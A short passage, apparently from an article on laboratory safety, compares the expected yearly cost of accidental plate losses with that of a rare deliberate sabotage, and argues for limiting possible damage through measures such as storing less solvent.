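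The answer affects how a laboratory spends its money. Better cameras and simulations can prevent many accidents even if a hostile agent could get around them. In a hypothetical laboratory, accidents ruin 20 plates a year at $500 each, a loss of $10,000. A deliberate act that caused $50 million of damage would add the same expected yearly loss if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

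Nobody knows whether the true probability is higher or lower than that. But a laboratory can reduce the possible damage without knowing it, for instance by storing less solvent or leaving its most dangerous equipment unconnected. These measures also help if the cause is an ordinary mistake.
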